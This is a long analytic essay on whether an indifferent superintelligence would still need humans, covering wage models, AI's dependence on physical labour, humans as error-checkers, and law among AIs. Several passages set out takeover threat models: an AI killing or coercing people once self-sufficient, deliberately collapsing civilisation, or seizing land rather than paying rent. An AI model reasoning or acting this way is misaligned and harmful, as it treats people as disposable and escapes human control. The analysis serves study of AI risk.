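One economic model divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing they take. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. At first automation raises wages, because machines take over some tasks while people are still scarce in the others. But each advance also leaves fewer tasks for the same number of workers. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, so some have to take jobs that machines can do just as well, and from then on no worker can earn more than the machine.

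This happens when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. In one example, capital is ten times labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, even though only people can still do the last tenth.

More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether saving and investment keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

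| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Automation continues at its historical pace | They keep rising along with output |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves many hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

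*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the state after the collapse as one in which labour and compute earn equal returns. The model measures capital in units that do as much work as one worker, so equal returns mean that a worker earns the same as the machine that could replace her. Smith is reassured that, in the model, wages don't fall to zero and people never become obsolete. But neither this model nor Restrepo's includes what a worker needs to live on, so they can't show that her wage would be enough.

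Two extensions of the model are relevant to Smith's argument. In the first, compute is scarce and earns very high returns for a while, but these attract investment until compute earns no more than any other kind of capital. In the second, production also requires something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. This slows the growth of capital, and automation always overtakes it eventually, even if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be. If the fixed resource receives 10% of income and automation proceeds at its historical pace, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. Scarcity therefore helps workers only if machines need the scarce thing and people don't.

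### Revisions from 2026

Work published in 2026 mostly accepts the ceiling on human wages but revises the assumptions around it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also concludes that AI's share of income approaches 100% once human thinking is no longer essential to production. But if AI can do only some essential tasks, workers move into the others, where they are scarce and well paid.

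*No Last Mile* (2026) models a permanent demand for data produced by people, which AI systems need because the world and their objectives keep changing. In its simulations, labour keeps about 6% of income, or about 8% if the data raises productivity somewhat more. Both figures depend on the assumption that the data never stops being useful.

In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation drives up the price of land and other things in fixed supply exactly when it reduces total real spending on automated goods, which leaves more to spend on everything else. If people respond to lower prices by buying so much more that their total spending on automated goods rises, rents fall. The fear of being priced off the land is therefore reasonable, but the outcome isn't inevitable even in theory.

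### The horse comparison

Horses are the standard example of workers replaced by machines. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Smith points out that food for horses was getting cheaper. Their numbers fell because they also took up urban land and human time, which had more profitable uses once there were motor vehicles.

People differ from horses in several ways that might keep them employed. One is that customers often want a person to serve them. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas predicts a growing "relational sector", in which the human provider is part of what the customer is paying for. He compares this growth to the shift that moved 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices. Neil Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom fans watch partly because they are human and have to struggle.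 Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work, such as that of priests and judges, that society may reserve for people even after machines can do it. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing.

Restrepo is less sure that such tastes would last, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that reserves work for people by slowing automation to maximise wage growth, and find that the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

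Human customers might accept that cost, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to. The horses that remain are kept because their owners like them, and an indifferent AI would have no such liking for humans. People could go on paying each other for haircuts and concerts as long as they had some other income, but the AI would gain nothing from the land and energy this used.

Unlike horses, people also own property. In Korinek and Suh's model, the same households supply the labour and own all the capital, so they get richer even while their wages collapse. Smith likewise assumes that people own the AI, but worries that it might one day successfully demand to own itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an economy in which people and AI both build up capital, as long as the AI respects human property rights.

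This reply can hold when the buyer is an AI, but it doesn't make people useful to the AI. An AI that paid someone rent would be paying for her land. If it killed her, it would keep the land and save the rent, whereas killing a worker would lose it her work.

Finally, people are more versatile than horses, and machines may be imperfect substitutes for human workers. A horse's main job was to pull things, so it had no other work to move to when engines could pull better. Zhu finds that the wage ceiling loosens when human and AI work aren't interchangeable. In the extreme case, where a job needs both in fixed proportions, cheaper AI doesn't lower the wage at all.

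This is the only one of the three replies that gives an indifferent AI a reason of its own to pay people for their work. If it needs work that only people can do, it has to get it from them. But Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming in the machines. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where wages recover, the hard tasks stay with people partly for legal or cultural reasons, which might not bind an AI. A few leftover jobs wouldn't be enough to keep wages up either. In their example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages collapsed while a tenth of all tasks still required people, because there were too many workers for the remaining work.

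## Physical work that AI still needs people for

AI still depends on people to help make and repair the chips, buildings and electricity supply it needs. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for when this dependence would end. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI self-sufficient if AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

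Just to survive, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power stations, chips and buildings. To grow, they could at first run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would have to mine more quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

### From the mine to the data centre

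Neel's *The Planetary Factory* lists some of the people who do this work now, including machine operators at bauxite mines in Guinea and Australia, indebted miners who dig cobalt from the hills around Kolwezi, and technicians in the chip factories of Hsinchu, Taiwan. An online map by Globaia shows about 400 mines, factories, offices and other sites in the AI supply chain.

Many of these places mostly serve other customers. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could account for 2% of world demand for copper and silicon, and more than a tenth of demand for gallium. An AI needs only a small share of a copper mine's output, but the whole mine has to keep working to supply it. If the human economy collapsed, the AI would have to run the mine itself.

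Chip factories also depend on what their workers know. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how hard this knowledge would be to replace. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in these factories and that people are there largely because machines break. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the equipment and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what technicians know about particular machines isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster than the rest of humanity, but it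 would still have to wait for each trial batch of chips.

Data centres take a lot of labour to build. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of data centre takes about five person-years of skilled work to build, and each megawatt of generating capacity about six. A 1,000-megawatt data centre and a power station of the same capacity would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, including 1.8 million hours of electricians' work on the data centre. CSIS expects the United States to need between 63,000 and 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years.

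### What robots can't do yet

Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, which would improve as AI did. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its cuts.

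Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robot hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees do farm work and welding with a simple two-pronged hook. On this view, machines have mainly lacked a competent operator. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour.

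This assumes the robot keeps working. If it broke down every week, it would save about $5,000 between repairs, so it would be worth using only if each repair cost less than that. Lee thinks this is why factories often prefer a simpler machine that does 90% of a task, with a person to carry the parts to it. He expects people and robots to work together like this for a long time.

### AI agents that hire people

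Some AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, already hire people for physical work. In April 2026, a shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

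RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers the same kind of hiring by the task. Its page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and gives inspecting a storefront and collecting a package as example tasks. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, which would be four cents a month per user.

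Much less work took place than the number of profiles suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the listings had drawn about 51,000 applications. Roughly a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, although a person could have been using them. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those were recorded as unfilled.

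*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings on 31 May, all but one on the marketplace RentAHuman. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of the listings. Of the 779 that advertised an actual task, nearly half asked for physical action, such as going somewhere in person. Only 72 carried a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot, and these came from 20 names. The labels are unverified, so even these listings may not have come from an AI acting on its own.

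Reporters who looked at individual jobs found that most were publicity. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself on the site for $5 an hour and heard from no one. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Another job paid 50 cents for each flyer he put up, but the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni* describes an agent that hired a man from Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. Human operators supervised throughout, and the man said he was never paid.

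A superintelligence could recruit people this way, since much weaker programs can already advertise a job, choose an applicant and give instructions. It would also find plenty of people willing to work. But the listings are a poor guide to what it would pay for, because they mostly reflect what today's companies want to advertise, whereas a superintelligence would have more use for someone who could repair an electrical transformer.

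### When AI could manage alone

Cotra thinks AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. Lee sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra assumes in her forecast that companies automate physical work at the same time as software, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She also thinks AI might not need large robots, because a superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory work that leads to microscopic, self-copying machines. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it could take decades.

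Lee bases his forecast partly on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where small delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

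Both forecasts count from today. For people living alongside a superintelligence, the important period is from its arrival until it no longer needs their physical work, and that could be much shorter. Binder's estimate is more relevant to this period because he starts from AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost and asks how fast the physical economy could then grow.

Binder uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. If factories could also build robots to staff them, the economy could put far more of its output into building more factories and robots. Assuming no new technology, Binder finds that output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for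 construction delays.

The first few years would be slower because robots and the machines needed to make them would both be scarce at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and total output several years. Factories might even hire more people during the boom. So a superintelligence that relied on ordinary robots would probably need human workers for some years after it arrived.

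This growth could continue even if machines couldn't do a few of the tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. But the workers also have to be in the right place. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine.

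Binder also finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. This partly answers Lee's concern about cost, but a robot that lasted only a week would cost far more than ten times as much per hour of work as one that lasted years.

AI could also do without most people long before it could do without everyone. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do, so they would need no expertise of their own. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, but that it would still take tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Nobody has worked out the number properly, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how it changes.

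### What dependence protects

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This is a strong reason not to kill the workforce early, but it protects only the people the AI needs and those who feed, train and look after them. Fifty million workers would be less than 1% of humanity. Cotra adds that AI could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for physical tasks. Once it needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on willing helpers or coerce them.

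AI's dependence on human workers doesn't guarantee them good pay either. CSIS notes that labour is a small part of a data centre's cost, while a shortage of electricians can leave hundreds of millions of dollars of investment idle. Electricians could demand a large share of that money if they all refused to work at once, but one worker acting alone has much less power. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applications, so anyone who held out for more money would have been easy to replace.

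An AI that loses a lot from delays also has a reason to stop depending on people. A robot electrician might be worth building even if it cost more than a human one, because it wouldn't take years to train and couldn't go on strike. Binder makes a similar point about governments, which have had to answer to their citizens partly because they have always needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he worries that full automation would put every government in that position.

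An AI might keep human workers even after robots could replace them, because of opportunity cost. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that is short of chips and pays people to maintain its servers, so it can use the chips to search for prime numbers instead of controlling robots. But this leaves people with access to the servers, which is a serious drawback if the AI doesn't trust them.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, argues that people are too useful to remove. They already work long hours to build power stations, make chips and dig up rare earths for AI, and they do it willingly and cheaply. He also thinks AI would rather be in space than compete with people for a wet planet. A superintelligence could encourage people to carry on and let them believe it was serving them.

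Stock describes how AI could destroy humanity, though he doesn't expect it to. It would wait a hundred years while people built robots to run the factories and came to rely on AI for everything else. Then it would switch itself off, let most people die in the collapse, and start up again without them. In this scenario, AI needs people only until they have built the robots that replace them. Stock also mentions that people could serve as insurance against an unforeseen crisis. That would be a reason to keep some people even after robots could do all the work, but a few thousand might be enough.

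## Humans as checkers and sources of information

Even an AI with enough robots to do all its physical work might want people for their judgement or for what it could learn from them. A worker is worth at most what it would cost to replace her, but a second opinion has value only if it sometimes improves what the AI does. Someone who is worse than the AI at everything could still be worth consulting if she noticed mistakes that it overlooked.

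Human checking or knowledge might be useful to an AI for four reasons: people make different mistakes than it does, they decide what they themselves want, the law can hold them responsible, and they show how evolved minds behave. In each case, a superintelligence might have a substitute that takes fewer resources.

### Mistakes that people wouldn't share

Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in one out of every 1,000 power plant designs, and each mistake costs it a million units of output. A person who catches a tenth of these mistakes saves it 100 units per design on average. But she also raises false alarms. If she objects to 5% of the good designs, and the AI spends 1,000 units looking into each objection, her false alarms cost it about 50 units per design. Her review is therefore worth about 50 units, before the AI pays her or waits for her. In general, its value is

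p × c × L − f × r

where p is the chance of a mistake, c the fraction of mistakes she catches, L the loss from each one, f the fraction of designs she wrongly objects to, and r the cost of looking into an objection.

If the AI becomes ten times more reliable, the first term falls to 10 units while the second stays at 50. Her review is then no longer worth having, even though she is as good at it as before. It becomes worthwhile again only if mistakes do more damage, as they might if the AI took on larger projects.

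In the formula, her value as a checker depends only on how many of this AI's mistakes she catches, not on whether she could have designed the plant herself. A copy of the AI would tend to overlook the same mistakes, so it could be a worse checker than a much less capable person.

Today's AI systems share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and don't consistently lean one way, averaging their forecasts cuts the squared error by about 15% when the correlation is 0.77 and by about 53% when it is 0.2.

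An independent forecast is worth much less when the other forecaster is far more accurate. If a person's errors were independent of the AI's but typically ten times as large, the best weighted average of their forecasts would cut the AI's squared error by only 1%. A superintelligence would gain little by asking people for estimates. It might gain more by asking them to look for blunders, since one good objection can make up for many useless ones.

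In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could get more varied advice by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy than people. Making those minds different enough may be hard. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that changing their architecture may not be enough to prevent this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Some of this similarity may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models would tend to choose those. The developers also weren't trying to make their models different, whereas a superintelligence that wanted variety could train its checkers on different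 data and for different purposes.

A superintelligence that designed its own checkers would still face two problems. First, it can't deliberately leave out a blind spot it doesn't know it has, so it might pass the same one on to every mind it designs. People wouldn't inherit blind spots from the AI, although an AI that learned from human writing may have picked up some of theirs. Second, a mind different enough to catch the AI's mistakes might also have different goals, and a capable AI with different goals is a more dangerous rival than a person. The superintelligence could reduce both problems by varying its checkers at random and keeping them confined. It would have to be very confident in its own methods to see no use for an outside view, but this is only a reason to consult a few people occasionally.

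For some tasks, a superintelligence wouldn't need an independent mind to check its work. It could write a formal proof that a design meets its requirements, and a simple program could check every step. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes mathematical proofs and protein folding as "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. But a proof can't show that the requirements were the right ones, or that the measurements behind them were accurate. People sometimes notice that requirements leave out something important, though this would be harder if the requirements ran to millions of lines.

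### What people want

People are the best source of information about what people want. An AI that buys zinc from humans, like the one in Thompson's example, has to know what price they would accept.

An AI could predict most of people's choices from the enormous records they have left of what they bought, wrote and complained about, instead of asking them. But these records go out of date as people change their minds and come across new things. Even an accurate prediction also can't replace a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a person's vote.

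These shortcomings matter to an indifferent AI only while it has to bargain with people. If it could simply take the zinc, it would not need to know the owner's price.

### Someone to hold responsible

When a bridge collapses or a patient dies, courts look for someone to hold responsible. An AI that did business under human law might therefore pay people to approve its work, even if they never found a mistake in it. Catalini and colleagues expect that, once AI can do most tasks cheaply, companies will compete on their ability to insure the results.

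But an AI could offer compensation without involving a person. It could set aside money to cover any damage and keep tamper-proof records of how it did the work. These substitutes aren't enough where the law requires a human who can hold a medical licence or go to prison. The AI would then need people for as long as courts can enforce that requirement against it, but it might not need many. Catalini and colleagues think the best checkers may end up in a few large firms with enough capital to cover the losses.

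### Evidence about other minds

Humans are the only known species to have built a technological civilisation. A superintelligence that expected to meet other civilisations might study people to learn how evolved minds compete, cooperate and keep promises. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that an AI's treatment of humanity could depend on whether it expects such encounters. The post cites Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, which implies that humans may have appeared early in the universe's history and that other civilisations are likely to follow.

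Instead of keeping humans alive, the AI could store genomes, historical records and brain scans, and use them to simulate people when it had a question. This would take far fewer resources than supporting a living population. But a simulation includes only what its builder measured, and the AI would need real people to check whether the simulation behaved as they do. Keeping some people alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so even a small doubt about the simulation might justify it.

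The chance to learn about aliens by studying humans is a reason to keep a sample of people, but not necessarily to treat them well. Laboratories keep mice to learn from them, and house them to suit the experiment. One species is also weak evidence about all the others, and an AI might learn more by simulating evolution many times from different starting points. Knowledge about aliens might not be useful for millions of years, while people would be most dangerous to the AI in its first few years. The AI could collect its records about people before deciding whether to keep them.

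### Why checking could become scarce

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking becomes the main limit on the economy as AI output becomes cheap. They compare the cost of having an AI do a task with the cost of having a person check it:

cost of doing = H / (K × (A + P))

cost of checking = w × t / S

In the first formula, H measures how complicated the task is, K is the amount of computing power, and A and P are the public and private knowledge available to the AI. In the second, w is the checker's wage, S is her experience, and t is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right. This might be milliseconds for a program that won't run, or years for an investment in a start-up. She is responsible for the result until then, so a long wait makes checking expensive even if she spends only an hour on it.

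More computing power lowers the cost of doing a task but not the cost of having a person check it. Suppose an AI spends $100 on computing to review a company's contracts, and a lawyer charges $200 to check the review. Checking is two-thirds of the total cost. If computing power increases tenfold, the AI's part costs $10 and checking is about 95% of the total. Companies will be tempted to skip the check, and Catalini and colleagues expect many of them to use work that nobody has checked.

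More experienced checkers don't necessarily solve the problem. In this model, an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast, but if her wage is eight times as high, each check costs twice as much. Experts may also become rarer, because beginners learn to judge work by doing it, and they lose this training when AI takes over the routine tasks. The experts' corrections also become training data for the AI that replaces them.

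All this could make human checkers scarce without making them valuable to an AI. If AI can check too, the cost of checking also falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by using the human's cost or the machine's, whichever is lower, and with enough computing power the machine's is always lower. Their argument then depends on AIs making the same mistakes as each other. An AI checker with the same blind spots as the AI that did the work will approve results that both got wrong, which gives people false confidence. Catalini and colleagues assume this effect is large but don't estimate it.

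Human buyers need to know whether an AI did what they intended or merely scored well on what they measured. A superintelligence working for itself would only have to check its results against its own goals. It might still share blind spots with its checkers, and people could help find the errors they all miss. It would also have to wait for the results of slow projects, but people could shorten the wait only if they predicted those results better than the AI did.

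### Do people make an AI's work worse?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people would only slow a superintelligence down, which means both that involving people takes time and that it doesn't improve the result. Their examples, chess and medical diagnosis, are about the quality of the result.

The broadest evidence on quality comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The differences are given as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that tasks scored differently can be compared. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95%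 confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
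| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, and people who are bad at it can't. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, so its situation would be more like the hotel review task.

But in over 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision. The losses show what happens when a worse judge can overrule a better one, and the worse judge's advice may still have had value. A superintelligence could ask for an opinion and then ignore it, but to benefit from asking, it would have to recognise when the opinion was right.

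In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the one from the earlier study, so this isn't evidence that people have become more of a burden. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an AI would do better to give people narrow jobs than to share every decision with them.

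### Where people added accuracy

Recent experiments suggest that people still add something to AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate computing budget. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

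The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same faults as the human experts, such as hand-picked test cases. The human experts recognised which faults were fatal, but the AI reviews mixed serious faults with minor complaints. The agents gave all of these similar weight and responded to the serious ones by adding caveats, when they should have started again.

The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because both papers were bad. In any case, judging which faults matter is a cognitive skill, so a superintelligence would by definition be very good at it.

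Correspondence chess has a longer record of people working with AI, because its rules allow players to use chess programs. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how this changed the game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov with a new move that he thought of and a computer confirmed. The move appeared to lose a piece unless a program searched deeply enough. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* calls players who worked this way "centaurs", though ChessBase was selling a database of their games at the time.

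Programs based on neural networks have since closed most of these gaps. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In some strong tournaments, every game is now drawn. Edwards thinks the main hope left for people is to exploit small advantages through long, slow manoeuvres. People may still contribute something despite the draws, since a slightly better player may be unable to beat an opponent with the same programs. But if human help no longer changes the result, an AI has little reason to trade for it.

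### Where people added mistakes or delay

A trial with GPT-4, a 2023 model, illustrates how people can fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, and randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which was 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though the interval is wide, from 2 to 30.

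Nobody tested why the physicians did so much worse than the model some of them were using. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they didn't take significantly longer with it, spending 519 seconds per case compared with 565 without it. The test provided all the relevant information in writing, so it didn't measure the physicians' ability to examine a patient.

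A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases about managing a patient's care, none with a clear right answer. Those who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who used only conventional resources. This shows that the AI helped the physicians, but an AI's reason to employ them would depend on whether they improved its work.

In programming, people may mainly add delay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the company's total tripled, but the number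 of reviewers grew by only half.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with comments | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company still accepted nearly the same share of changes, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. If human reviewers had been catching many serious mistakes that AI reviewers missed, we would expect more changes to need undoing. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are crude, because they miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The developers also chose when to start using AI. AI review therefore seems to have been an adequate substitute for some human review in the short run, but the study doesn't show whether the company could do without review altogether.

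Reviewing AI's work also takes people more effort than reviewing human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Extra rounds take time, but they could also mean reviewers found more to correct.

Many projects avoid the delay by not reviewing the work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor,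 which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it. Catalini and colleagues predict roughly this behaviour, but it shows only that checking is inconvenient, since projects could be skipping reviews that would have been worth the wait.

### Tests built around human goals

All of these AI systems were working for people, on tasks that people had chosen. Experts wrote the scoring rules for the medical cases, and the researchers who rejected the AI's papers also decided what counted as good research. Human judgement was bound to look valuable in such tests because it was the standard, but an indifferent superintelligence wouldn't care whether its work met that standard.

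Other features of the tests make people look less useful than they might be. The AI usually couldn't decide when to ask for help or overrule a bad answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their analysis excludes tasks that people and AI can do together but that one of them can't do alone. But people could understand nearly all the tasks, which may not be true of a superintelligence's work.

A better test would give an AI a goal whose success didn't depend on anyone's opinion, let it pay people for advice, and see whether it kept paying. Chess comes closest, because the rules determine who wins. According to ChessBase, programs became too strong for the best human players in about 2005, yet in 2017 Edwards was still finding moves that programs had missed. People therefore remained useful for at least twelve years after programs overtook them. A superintelligence might also need human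 advice for a while after overtaking people, but it could improve much faster than chess programs did.

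## Humans in an AI's dealings with other agents

An AI that gained nothing from people's work or judgement might still have reason to treat them well if it had to deal with other powerful AIs. It might depend on a legal system that also protects people, want to avoid a reputation for stealing, or use people as go-betweens.

All of this requires more than one powerful AI. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether there will be more than one. One AI might get so far ahead that the others don't matter, or several might build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, sees a 5–10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more chips. Progress speeds up if software efficiency doubles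 more than once each time total research effort doubles, and slows down if it doubles less than once. Assadi thinks the recent figure for AI is about as likely as not to be above one, though he calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy, and recent research also had a growing supply of chips and data. One AI could also get ahead more gradually, without such an explosion.

### A law that covers everyone

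Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares living off property among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree mainly needs the locals to respect her property, and their tastes and goals matter much less.

Hanson argues that robots with different goals will have disputes, and that fighting over them would be wasteful. They will therefore want a law that settles disputes and makes trade the main way of getting things. If the same law also keeps the peace between robots and people, robots can't rob people without weakening a law they rely on themselves. This holds even if they don't like people or need their work. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson says people would still have something to fear. He recommends that people and robots live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and share institutions for keeping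 the peace.

Legal scholars disagree about whether AIs would need law. *Superintelligence and Law* expects AI agents to use contracts and courts when they cooperate and compete with others. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture at the University of Oxford, took the opposite view. According to its abstract, people value law because they can't process much information, are prone to favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less use for it. But Assadi points out that even perfectly rational parties can fail to make a deal, because each may have secrets it can't reveal without losing an advantage, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word. AIs would therefore probably need something that did the job of law.

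Laws among AIs might not protect people. Two AIs can agree to leave each other's property alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that takes from humans to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, which nobody sees as a sign that he will steal from his neighbours.

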